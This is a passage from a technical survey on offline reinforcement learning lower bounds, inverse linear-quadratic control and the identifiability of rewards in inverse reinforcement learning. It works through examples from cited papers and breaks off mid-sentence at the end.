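- **Bellman completeness.** In version 2, backing up the value function of version 1 gives different values for planted and unplanted states. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible planted subset. The required number of records grows with the logarithm of the class size, which would now be roughly proportional to the number of states.
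- **Pushforward concentrability.** This condition bounds the ratio between the probability of every possible transition and the frequency of its destination in the log, even for transitions from unreachable states. It would force the log to include Z, and a single reward there would separate the two versions.
- **A class of weight functions.** If the learner also has a small class that contains the ratio between the relevant policy's occupancy and the log's frequencies, it can reweight the records to remove the irrelevant ones. Knowing such a class in advance may be unrealistic.
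- **Deterministic transitions.** One record then shows everything about where an action leads, so minimizing the Bellman error works.

### Four candidates and no safe choice

With Bellman completeness, all-policy concentrability is enough. The pessimistic method of Jiang and Xie needs coverage of only one policy, but its function class must contain the value function of every policy it considers. Many practical algorithms estimate only the optimal value function. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a Bellman-complete class containing this one function is not enough when the log covers the optimal policy well, even with four candidate functions and a concentrability of 2.

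Their problem has three steps. At the start, the learner chooses between u and v. One of them has an average reward of 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in a large group B. The other has an average reward of 1/2 and leads to a random state in an equally large group A. All states in group A then lead to a final state s_A, and all states in group B lead to s_B, without any reward. The final choice is between x, y and z:

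| Final state | Reward for z | Reward for one of x and y | Reward for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| s_B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The log contains u and v equally often, but only z in the final states. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so the log covers it well. Under optimal play, both final states and every state in both groups have value 1. There are four candidate functions, one for each combination of which first action is better and which of x and y carries a penalty of 2. Backing up any final-step candidate gives 1 for all the middle states, and backing those up gives the correct values at the start, so the class is Bellman complete.

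To act well, the learner must find out which first action leads to group B. It can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. It can also look for a middle state that appears in one record as the result of u or v and in another as the start of a transition to s_A or s_B, which takes about √S records. Until one of these methods works, it can only guess. If it guesses wrong and reaches s_A, z gives no reward, and choosing at random between the untried x and y would lose 0.5 on average. Guessing at the start and then taking z therefore loses 1/2 + Δ/2 compared with the optimal policy.

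The full lower bound for an average loss of ε is on the order of (1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²) records. With Δ = 0.01 and at least 100 million states, this is on the order of 10,000/ε. Complete trajectories would be enough to find the answer in this three-step problem, but Liu and colleagues also build longer problems in which they are not.

Surprisingly, a difference of only Δ between the values of two actions can cause a loss of about one half, whereas in simpler problems confusing two such actions loses only about Δ. Here the two first actions differ by Δ only if the learner plays optimally afterwards, and the learner can't tell from the log how to do that in s_A. If the class also contained the value functions of policies that always choose z, it would distinguish group A, which is worth 0 under such a policy, from group B, which is worth 1. Pessimism over policies would then work again, but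 the class would be much larger.

Liu and colleagues divide the loss into two parts:

expected loss ≤ decision complexity + λ × estimation error

The estimation error is the largest squared average Bellman error, under the true optimal policy, among the candidates the data have not ruled out. The decision complexity is the worst loss the learner's best choice of policy could suffer in any environment compatible with those candidates, after subtracting λ times a similar error measured in that environment. The number λ > 0 sets the balance between the two. In the three-step problem, a wrong candidate for the first action has a Bellman error of Δ, so the estimation error is only Δ², or 0.0001 for Δ = 0.01. The decision complexity stays close to one half unless λ is of order 1/Δ².

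The learner's loss also depends on how it uses the remaining candidates. Suppose one candidate gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common form of pessimism adopts the second candidate, because its best value is lower, and so takes the second action. This loses 1 if the first candidate is true. Comparing the worst case of each action instead favors the first action, which can lose at most 0.02. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues extends this more cautious comparison to problems with many steps, but no decision rule can remove the ambiguity in their lower bound.

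To restore learning, an added assumption must control the decision complexity. A large gap between the best and second-best actions in every state is enough, because the learner can then soon identify the best action from the data wherever the optimal policy goes. For continuous actions, a curvature condition can replace the gap by requiring the value to fall sufficiently as the action moves away from the best one. Any such condition works together with Bellman completeness or a suitable class of weight functions, which control the estimation error. Better coverage also helps, since a log that covered all policies would include x and y in s_A, and the learner could earn 1 there. Linear function classes are an exception to the negative result. Golowich and Moitra showed in 2024 that completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are enough for them.

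Another remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty makes the best policy unique and prevents it from changing abruptly when the estimated values change slightly. Liu and colleagues show that the number of records needed with regularization grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. But the guarantee applies to the penalized objective, so a policy that meets it may still earn much less than the highest possible reward.

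## When does an optimal controller's trajectory reveal its cost function?

The offline reinforcement learning logs discussed so far contain rewards, and the linear-quadratic problems have a known cost. Suppose instead that a log contains only states and inputs from a controller that minimizes an unknown cost. Inverse optimal control, the control engineer's name for inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the cost from the behavior.

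Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem in his 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) traces the theory for linear systems with quadratic costs to that paper. Kalman asked whether a given feedback law minimizes any quadratic cost. If it does, we can also ask how many different costs it minimizes.

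### A gain of 2 fixes a ratio of 4

Let x be a cart's distance from its target, and let the controller set the velocity directly, so dx/dt = u. The controller minimizes the integral of qx² + ρu² over all future time, where q is the state cost and ρ the control cost. In the log, the controller always applies u = −2x, a feedback gain of 2.

The lowest total cost from x has the form Px², where P is also unknown. If the controller is optimal, the cost it pays at each moment exactly offsets the fall in future cost:

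qx² + ρu² + 2Pxu = 0

The input also minimizes the left-hand side, so the derivative with respect to u is zero:

2ρu + 2Px = 0

Inserting u = −2x into the second equation gives P = 2ρ. The first then gives q = 4P − 4ρ = 4ρ, so the state weight q is four times the control weight ρ. The pairs (q, ρ) = (4, 1) and (8, 2) fit equally well, because doubling a cost function doesn't change which behavior minimizes it. A longer trajectory gives the same two equations, so it doesn't remove this ambiguity. Researchers usually remove it by fixing one weight, such as ρ = 1.

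Both equations are linear in the unknowns q, ρ and P, so once the actions are known from the log, finding the cost function is a linear algebra problem. Computing a gain from a cost function, by contrast, requires solving a nonlinear equation.

### The recovery matrix

*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to nonlinear systems and to short stretches of a trajectory. It assumes that the dynamics are known and that the cost is a weighted sum of features from a list of r candidates, such as squared distance and squared input.

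On an optimal trajectory, a tiny change to any input leaves the total cost unchanged to first order. The change affects the features within the recorded stretch, and it affects the unknown later cost only through the state at the end of that stretch. If the state has n variables, a vector of n unknown numbers, called the costate λ, describes this effect on the later cost. Each recorded input therefore gives one linear equation in the r weights and the n entries of λ. The recovery matrix contains the coefficients of these equations.

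Suppose the cart moves in steps, with xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + uₖ, and pays ω₁xₖ² + ω₂uₖ² at each step. It starts at 8 and moves to 4 and then to 2, so the log contains the pairs (4, −4) and (2, −2). Raising the first input slightly would raise both recorded states, while raising the second would raise only the last one. Setting both effects on the total cost to zero gives

12ω₁ − 8ω₂ + λ = 0

4ω₁ − 4ω₂ + λ = 0

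Subtracting the equations gives ω₂ = 2ω₁, so the cart minimizes a multiple of x² + 2u².

The recovery matrix has rows (12, −8, 1) and (4, −4, 1), so its rank is 2. This is the maximum possible rank, r + n − 1, because the true weights and costate are always a nonzero solution. Jin and colleagues prove that reaching this rank is enough to determine the weights up to scale. Further records don't narrow the answer further. If the cart moves on to 1, for example, the new equations still give ω₂ = 2ω₁ and the rank stays at 2. A cart at rest on its target would produce the row (0, 0, 1) at every step, so the rank would stay at 1 however long the log. The rank measures how informative the data are for a given list of features. With m inputs, reaching the required rank takes at least (r + n − 1)/m records, rounded up.

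The list of candidate features matters as much as the data. If we add x⁴, three records are enough to show that its weight is zero. If we list only u², the rank rises to r + n and no nonzero weights fit, which shows that the list is missing something. Adding the product xu causes a more serious problem. In this system

2xₖuₖ − uₖ² = xₖ² − xₖ₋₁²

and the right-hand side adds up to −x₀² over a trajectory that ends at the target. We can therefore add any multiple of 2xu − u² to the cost without affecting which inputs are best. With three features the required rank is 3, but it never rises above 2. Jin and colleagues prove that this always happens when independent sets of weights explain the same trajectory. A longer list is more likely to contain the true features, but it is also more likely to create an ambiguity that no data can resolve.

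With noisy data, the smallest singular value is never exactly zero, so Jin and colleagues divide the second-smallest by the smallest and wait until this ratio passes a threshold. They tested the recovery matrix on a simulated linear system with two states, one input and three features. Older methods that ignore the costate at the end of the stretch needed about 25 records when the log began at step 1 and about 60 when it began at step 3, because the most informative motion came early. When the log began at step 6 or later, those methods gave wrong weights, including a negative state cost, until the records reached the end of the 100-step trajectory. The recovery-matrix method found the right weights after about 20 records wherever the log began.

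### Two gains cannot fix three unknowns

Now let the controller set the cart's acceleration, so the state consists of a position x₁ and a velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u

Fix the control cost at 1 and let the state cost be

q₁₁x₁² + 2q₁₂x₁x₂ + q₂₂x₂²

The log shows the feedback law u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂. The same two optimality conditions now give

q₁₁ = k₁²

q₂₂ = k₂² − 2k₁

q₁₂ + p₁₁ = k₁k₂

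where p₁₁ is the unknown coefficient of x₁² in the future cost. The trajectory contains information about only two gains, while the state cost has three unknowns. With gains of 1 and 2, q₁₁ is 1 and q₂₂ is 2, but q₁₂ can be anything between about −1.41 and 1.41. (Outside this range, some states would have a negative cost.)

In the cost, q₁₂ multiplies 2x₁x₂, which is the rate of change of x₁² because x₂ is the rate of change of x₁. The integral of 2x₁x₂ over a trajectory that ends at the target is −x₁(0)², which depends only on where the cart started. The controller can't influence this term, so its behavior contains no information about q₁₂, regardless of the starting points or the length of the log.

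An engineer who assumes that q₁₂ = 0 gets a unique answer, but only because the assumption fixes a number that the trajectory doesn't determine. As with the cart whose gearing tied energy use to speed, whether the assumption is correct matters only when someone reuses the cost function in a system where x₂ is not the rate of change of x₁.

We can also use the equations to answer Kalman's question for this system. Gains of 1 and 1 bring the cart to its target, but they would be optimal only if q₂₂ were −1, so no cost of this form with nonnegative state costs makes that controller optimal. A log can therefore sometimes refute the assumption that the expert is optimal.

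### The inverse Bellman error

Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space*, turns the optimality conditions into a method that learns while the expert is acting. For candidate weights, the inverse Bellman error is the amount by which the first condition fails at a recorded state and input. For the one-dimensional cart it is

δ = qx² + ρu² + 2Pxu

The candidate q = 5, ρ = 1, P = 2 has an error of 1 at x = 1, u = −2. An ordinary Bellman error tests a value function against known rewards, but here the costs are also unknown. Requiring zero error gives only one equation, q + 4ρ = 4P, for three unknowns, so Kamalapurkar also uses the condition that the input is optimal.

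Setting every weight to zero satisfies both conditions, because every action then has zero cost and is optimal. Kamalapurkar fixes one control weight to exclude this solution, collects the equations from a history stack of recorded data, and finds the other weights by least squares. The usual least-squares formula requires the data matrix to have full rank, but the matrix for the cart with position and velocity never does. With ρ = 1, the cart problem has six unknowns, three in the state cost and three in the future cost, but the matrix has rank 5 at most. Any solution still satisfies every equation after p₁₁ is raised by 1 and q₁₂ is lowered by 1.

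### Learning an equivalent cost

Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for finding an equivalent solution in such cases. An equivalent solution is a cost that may differ from the expert's but has the same optimal feedback law. The linear dynamics are known, and the learner estimates the state from measurements of the expert's inputs and the system's outputs.

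The method repeatedly corrects the weights in proportion to the remaining errors in the equations, instead of inverting the data matrix. If at least one set of weights satisfies all the equations, these errors converge to zero even when the matrix lacks full rank. The solution the learner reaches depends on its initial guess. With exact states, the same correction gain for every weight and an initial guess of zero, the learner would converge to p₁₁ = q₁₂ = 1 for the cart with gains 1 and 2. It would reach this answer, and produce the correct controller, whether the expert's true q₁₂ was 0, 1 or −1.

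Zero error on the records does not by itself guarantee an equivalent solution, because the records may be too alike. Town and colleagues call the data finitely informative if, within some finite time, they meet three conditions:

- The recorded states span the whole state space, so only one feedback law fits the inputs.
- The matrices xxᵀ span all symmetric matrices, so a quadratic function that is zero at every recorded state must be zero everywhere.
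- At least one set of weights satisfies all the recorded equations.

The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but the product x₁x₂ is zero at both, so they can't reveal an error in a cross term unless a state such as (1, 1) is added. The learner can check all three conditions with its stored data. The conditions can hold even when the data matrix lacks full rank, since they guarantee the right behavior rather than a unique cost function.

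In practice, more than one cost function often explains the same behavior. Engineers often split an aircraft's motion into longitudinal and lateral parts that don't affect each other. Multiplying every lateral cost by five leaves the best controller for each part unchanged, so flight data cannot show how the pilot would trade one part off against the other. Town and colleagues simulated a three-state, three-input system with this kind of structure. The learned feedback law came close to the expert's, but the cost matrices converged to different values. When they changed one entry of the dynamics so that the parts affected each other, the same method recovered the true cost.

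### Who does the exploring?

To meet the conditions in this simulation, Town and colleagues added 20 sine waves to the expert's input, so the data did not come from the expert's own motion alone. Each wave had a magnitude of 0.5 and a random frequency between 0.001 and 1 hertz. They chose 20 because the problem had 14 unknown weights, by analogy with the rule for persistent excitation. The learner had access to the added signal and subtracted it from the total input to recover the expert's own input.

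The learner never chose an action, so in that sense it did not explore. But the disturbance still moved the system in ways the expert hadn't chosen, which on a real aircraft would carry the same risks as a probing signal in adaptive control. An engineer with a finished log can't add a disturbance. The method also relies on the expert responding to the disturbance with the same feedback law as before. A linear controller does so by design, but a human pilot who feels the aircraft shaking may not.

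This simulation is therefore not evidence that ordinary expert behavior is informative enough. Ordinary operation may still supply the variety, for example through different starting points or gusts of wind, if the learner can measure the state accurately. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems*, suggest asking the demonstrator what input it would apply in a randomly selected state. Nobody has to fly the aircraft into that state, but a person's answer may differ from what they would actually do. None of these additions would reveal the cart's q₁₂, because every answer would follow the same two gains.

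### Predictable actions under an unknown cost

Many controllers use receding-horizon control, which means they plan a fixed number of steps ahead, apply only the first planned input and then plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) analyzes what the applied inputs reveal about the cost function when the learner knows the dynamics and the planning horizon.

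For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the first input is always an affine function of the state:

u = Mx + b

The matrix M has mn entries and the offset b has m. The offset comes from linear terms in the cost, such as a preference for a position other than zero. If the cost has p unknown parameters after fixing its scale, identifying them from N records requires

p ≤ Nm and p ≤ m(n + 1)

Without linear terms, b is zero and the second limit falls to mn. More records can relax the first limit but not the second. With two states and one input, mn is 2, so a full state-cost matrix, which has three unknowns, again cannot be identified.

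The affine form also determines which new records are useful. Suppose the expert applies −1 at the state (1, 0) and −2 at (0, 1). Every affine rule that fits these records gives −1.5 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) and 0 at (2, −1), farther along the same line. All such rules agree everywhere on this line, so another record there would add no information about the rule. The line is the affine hull of the two states, the set of all their weighted combinations with weights that add up to 1.

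All the remaining costs predict the same action at any state in the affine hull of the recorded states. The learner can therefore predict that action exactly without knowing the true cost, but a new record there can't rule out any of the remaining costs. When the cost has no linear terms, both results extend to the linear span of the recorded states. Once the affine hull of n + 1 recorded states covers the entire state space, the learner can predict every action under that planning horizon, even if the cost is still ambiguous.

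Outside the hull, the prediction error is at most the distance to the hull times the size of the difference between the candidate's matrix M and the expert's. In the example, the state (1, 1) is about 0.71 from the line, so if the matrices differ by at most 0.5, the predicted input is off by at most about 0.35. The learner doesn't know the expert's M, so applying the bound requires a separate limit on that difference. The result also depends on the affine rule. If the motor reaches its maximum force in some states, records from other states no longer determine the input there.

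An inferred cost can be more useful than a copied policy when the planning horizon changes. In a simulation with two states and one input, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil inferred a cost from eight records of an expert that planned 10 steps ahead. They then predicted the expert's inputs at 1,000 new states for shorter horizons:

| Planning horizon | Mean error with inferred cost | Mean error with copied feedback law |
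|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 2 steps | 0.38 | 1.86 |

The state-cost matrix had three unknown entries, one more than the limit of two, so the records could not identify it. The inferred matrix differed from the true one, but it still gave much better predictions than the copied law, which cannot adapt to a new horizon. The remaining errors are unsurprising, since two costs that lead to the same inputs with a 10-step plan can lead to different inputs with a 2-step plan.

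### When the dynamics are unknown too

The methods above require a model of the dynamics, either known beforehand or estimated from other data. If the learner must also find the model from the expert's trajectory, a constant gain is not enough. Suppose the cart follows dx/dt = ax + bu with a and b unknown, and the log again shows u = −2x. The distance then changes at the rate (a − 2b)x. If the log shows it shrinking at the rate 2x, the learner knows only that a − 2b = −2. The ratio of state cost to control cost depends on which pair is correct:

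| Dynamics (a, b) | Rate a − 2b | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5) | −2 | 12 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 4 |
| (1, 1.5) | −2 | 1.33 |

Yu and Ni show that a deadline can resolve this. An expert minimizing cost only up to a fixed time usually changes its gain as that time approaches. With dx/dt = u, a cost ratio of 4 and no extra cost on the final state, the gain is close to 2 long before the deadline and falls to 0 at the end. When the gain is 0, the state's rate of change gives a, and comparing it with the earlier rate gives b. With several inputs, the changes in the gain must cover every input direction.

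When the cart with position and velocity has a deadline T, the cross term adds q₁₂(x₁(T)² − x₁(0)²) to the total cost. A different cost on the final position can cancel the x₁(T)² term, so q₁₂ remains ambiguous if the final cost is unrestricted. Yu and Ni rule this out by assuming that the final cost is a known multiple of the state cost. They also fix the overall scale of the control cost and require initial states that span the state space.

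Under these assumptions, three numbers measure how well the data determine the dynamics and the cost. The first is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of the states, and the second is the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for the gain's deviations from its average. The third is the smallest change in the optimality equations that a unit change in the cost can produce. If all three are positive, exact trajectories determine both the dynamics and the cost. Values near zero mean noise can cause large errors.

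Yu and Ni tested this on a simulated system with four states and two inputs, with noise at about a thousandth of the signal's power. They ran 30 trials in each of three settings, and the table gives the mean relative errors. The last column compares the expert's trajectories with those of a controller designed from the recovered model and cost.

| Data | Dynamics error | Cost error | Trajectory mismatch |
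|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trajectories, 2-second deadline | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 8 trajectories, 0.2-second deadline, initial states a fifth as large | 1.936 | 0.677 | 0.102 |
| 12 trajectories, 2-second deadline, cost inferred from the first 0.09 seconds | 0.066 | 0.658 | 0.525 |

In the 0.2-second setting, the gain had little time to vary, and the learner recovered neither the dynamics nor the cost accurately. When Yu and Ni inferred the cost from only the first 0.09 seconds, the dynamics were still accurate because they were estimated from the full two seconds. The measures for the states and the dynamics stayed close to their values in the best setting, while the cost measure fell to 0.056, correctly indicating that the problem was in the cost inference. Unlike the cart's unknown q₁₂, this error in the cost affected behavior, as the mismatch of 0.525 shows. A longer stretch of the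 same trajectories would have reduced the error.

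## Why can unlimited records of one expert fail to determine the reward?

The cart's cross term q₁₂ stayed unknown because it only added an amount that depended on where the cart started. Every Markov decision process has a similar ambiguity, usually with one undetermined number per state instead of one in total. To separate this ambiguity from a shortage of data, suppose the log is unlimited and visits every state, so the learner knows the expert's policy π and the transition probabilities exactly. (Unvisited states add a separate problem.) Suppose also that the learner knows the expert's discount factor and has the right model of how the expert chooses.

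### An expert who randomizes

An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any such behavior. They therefore study an expert whose randomness carries information about how much better one action is than another. This expert maximizes the expected discounted sum of

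r(s, a) − λ log π(a | s)

The second term rewards unpredictability, because −log π(a | s) is large for actions that the expert rarely takes. Its average over actions is the entropy of the policy, and λ > 0 is the entropy weight. With Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] as before, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

and the sum runs over the actions. V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values. If λ = 1 and one action's Q-value is higher than another's by 1, the expert chooses it about 2.7 times as often. The learner can therefore work back from choice frequencies to differences in Q within a state, but not to the split between immediate reward and later value.

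### One free number per state

Taking logarithms of the policy gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s). Replacing Q by its definition and writing v for the value function, we get

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Every reward that explains the expert must have this form. Conversely, Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, the reward on the left makes π the optimal policy and v its value function.

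To see why, choose any v and define r by the formula. Then r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals v(s) + λ log π(a | s). Inserting this into the smoothed maximum gives

λ log Σ exp( v(s)/λ + log π(a | s) ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. That equation has only one solution, since applying its right-hand side to two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ. Hence v is the value function, and the policy formula returns π.

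With S states and A actions, the reward has SA unknown entries. The policy gives only S(A − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves S free numbers, one for each v(s). Of these, S − 1 can matter. The remaining one is harmless because adding a constant k to every v(s) adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, which never changes behavior.

### Two rewards behind one policy

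Take two states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state. The expert picks each action half the time in both states, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. The value functions (0, 0) and (1, 0) then give these rewards:

| State and action | Next state | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 1 | −0.693 | −0.593 |
| State 1, switch | 2 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
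| State 2, stay | 2 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| State 2, switch | 1 | −0.693 | −1.593 |

Under the second reward, switching out of state 1 gives 0.9 more immediate reward than staying. But staying keeps the agent in a state worth 1 more, or 0.9 after discounting. The two effects cancel, so the expert is indifferent. In state 2 the advantages of switching and staying are reversed, and they cancel again.

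The first reward is log π. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a trivial estimate that fits any observed policy perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

The rewards make different predictions once the transitions change. Suppose the switch breaks, so that both actions leave the agent where it is. The next state no longer depends on the action, and only the immediate rewards matter. Under the second reward, the odds of choosing "switch" in state 1 become e^0.9 to 1, or 71%. If the two actions instead exchange their effects, the immediate reward and the value of the next state favor the same action:

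| Environment | "Switch" under first reward, either state | Under second reward, state 1 | Under second reward, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Switch broken | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| Effects exchanged | 50% | 86% | 14% |

### Why the difference cancels

Any two rewards that produce the same policy differ by v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] for some function v. Ng, Harada and Russell studied such terms in 1999 as potential-based shaping, which adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward of each move. The potential Υ can be any function of the state, and here Υ = −v. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Υ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state s₀, so the best policy stays the same.

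Shaping that depends on the actual move between states cancels under any transition probabilities. The broken switch changed the prediction in the example because the table attaches rewards to actions. An agent that presses the broken switch in state 1 still collects the extra 1 meant to offset arriving in state 2, although it never gets there. If the extra amounts depended on the state actually reached, both actions in state 1 would earn the same extra 0.1 and the prediction would stay at 50%. New transitions therefore pose less risk to a learner who knows that the reward depends on outcomes in this way, though a new discount factor would still break the cancellation.

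### A second discount factor

An expert with the same reward but different patience values the next state differently, which helps to separate immediate reward from later value. For v = (c, 0), the immediate advantage of switching out of state 1 is 0.9c. State 1 is always worth c more than state 2, whatever the discount factor, because each of its actions pays c more than the action in state 2 that leads to the same place. An expert with discount factor γ₂ therefore chooses "switch" in state 1 with log-odds

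(0.9 − γ₂) c

If γ₂ = 0.5 and the second expert also switches half the time, c is 0 and the first reward is right up to a constant. If the second expert instead switches 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.4 and c is 1.

With γ₂ = 0.89, the same experiment can distinguish the two rewards only in principle. Their predicted probabilities are 50% and 50.25%, so it would take about 160,000 choices in state 1 for the gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 100 for γ₂ = 0.5. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, recovery depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

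In larger problems, a second discount factor may not be enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition. Each action has a transition matrix, whose row s lists the probabilities of the next states after taking that action in state s. Subtracting every other action's matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences gives one matrix. The behavior of two experts with different discount factors in the same environment determines the reward up to a constant if and only if this stacked matrix has rank S − 1, where S is the number of states. In the example, the only difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the rank is 1, as required. If no action affected the next state, the rank would be 0 and a second discount factor would add no information about the reward.

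A deadline can also make it possible to tell rewards apart from a single expert's behavior, as it did for the linear systems of Yu and Ni. Suppose the expert has two decisions left and nothing afterwards counts. Under the second reward, it switches out of state 1 half the time at the first decision and 71% of the time at the last, when the next state has no value. Under the first reward, it switches half the time at both decisions. Cao and colleagues prove that one expert suffices if the reward is constant over time, the learner knows the final reward, and the actions produce sufficiently varied paths. In a deterministic environment where the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, a horizon of d + 1 is enough.

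### A second environment

Two experts may also share a reward but face different transitions. The formula for r then holds for each of them, with value functions v₁ and v₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every action a,

(I − γ₁T₁(a)) v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂(a)) v₂ = λ ( log π₂(a) − log π₁(a) )

where log π₁(a) lists the first expert's log-probability of a in each state. The right-hand side is known, so this is a linear system with 2S unknowns. Rolland and colleagues form the matrix with one block row for each action,

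[ I − γ₁T₁(a) , I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and prove that the experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2S − 1. Full rank, 2S, is impossible because adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy. This test plays the part that the rank condition plays for a history stack, except that it examines the environments instead of the records.

In the two-state example, the required rank is 3. Observing the expert twice in the original environment gives only rank 2, but observing it once there and once with the broken switch gives rank 3, which is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all reached the required rank of 35. With three experts, the required rank is 3S − 1, where S is the number of states.

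In practice the learner estimates the transitions, and a tiny error can raise a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second-smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth (in spectral norm), the true matrix passes the test whenever

σ > ε √(2A) × max(γ₁, γ₂)

With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, σ must exceed about 0.025.

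A single expert who adapts to a changing environment provides the same evidence as two experts, as long as the reward stays the same.

### What no action can influence

Many problems contain an exogenous variable, such as the weather or the stock market, whose next value depends only on its current one. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such problems the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, no matter how many experts the learner observes or how much their environments differ.

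Suppose we add a bonus of 5 to every action on rainy days. Actions don't change the expected total of future bonuses, which depends on today's weather and how the weather develops. So the bonus adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state, and the policy stays the same. The same is true for every expert, including those in rainier places.

The missing information is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather. It would matter if someone used the reward to decide whether the agent should move to a drier region, because the total bonus would then depend on that decision.

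### Assuming more about the reward

Extra assumptions can replace extra experts. The most common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, staying and switching must then have the same reward, so 0.1c = c and c is 0. This gives a unique answer that fits the expert's behavior perfectly, but the answer is wrong if the second reward in the table is the true one.

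Behavior can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, the log-odds of switching are γ(V(2) − V(1)) in state 1 and the negative of that in state 2, so an expert who switches 70% of the time in both states can't have a state-only reward.

Even correctly assuming that the reward depends only on the state may not be enough to determine it. For example, an agent might move on a chessboard where every action leads to a square of the other color. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from every black one leaves behavior unchanged, because each white bonus cancels against the black penalty one step later. Cao and colleagues show that the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the next state, the action affects the function's expected value in at least one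 state. The chessboard fails this condition because the next square's color never depends on the action. The condition is equivalent to the one for two discount factors.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced, relies on this kind of assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's and builds a shaping term into the classifier's score. Kang shows that with deterministic transitions, a perfectly trained classifier's score equals log π(a | s), which the learner could get by counting the expert's choices. The method can separate the score into reward and potential only if the reward depends on the state alone and the transitions are sufficiently connected, so its success depends on those conditions rather than on the adversarial training.

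Known features can help identify the reward even when there are exogenous variables. Rolland and colleagues modeled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so the test requires a matrix rank of 799, but data from two experts facing different volatility give a rank of only 552. The researchers then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, capital after depreciation and investment. With these features, the enlarged matrix reaches its full rank of 803, and the data determine all three weights exactly. No combination of the three quantities equals a bonus that depends on productivity alone, so the features exclude alternative rewards that add such a bonus.

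When the reward may change over time, each time step adds another S free numbers. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest explanation in two ways. One method finds the reward sequence with the fewest changes. It starts at the final step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy there. When none can, it records a change and starts a new interval. They prove that this method gives the minimum number of changes and runs in polynomial time. The other method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features beforehand. This requires minimizing the rank of a matrix, which is hard, so they solve a convex approximation instead.

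These preferences for simplicity pick one reward from those that fit, though several can tie for the fewest changes. If the expert's reward changed often, the method would still return a steadier one that fits equally well.

### The econometrician's version

Economists developed the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. In this model, a person always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the observer doesn't see. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve, the probability that action a has the highest sum of Q-value and shock is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). This is the entropy-regularized policy with λ = 1.

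Kang proves that a model in which people randomize deliberately and one in which they respond to hidden shocks have the same Q-values, policy and distribution of records, provided the shocks have mean zero and unit scale. No log of states and actions can therefore distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust find hidden shocks more natural for people, since it isn't clear why anyone would value the entropy of their own decisions.

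Economists have their own way of removing the ambiguity, which Magnac and Thesmar analyzed in 2002. They assume that in every state s the learner knows the reward of one action a_s, the anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification. With λ = 1, the general formula for the reward, applied to the anchor and rearranged, gives

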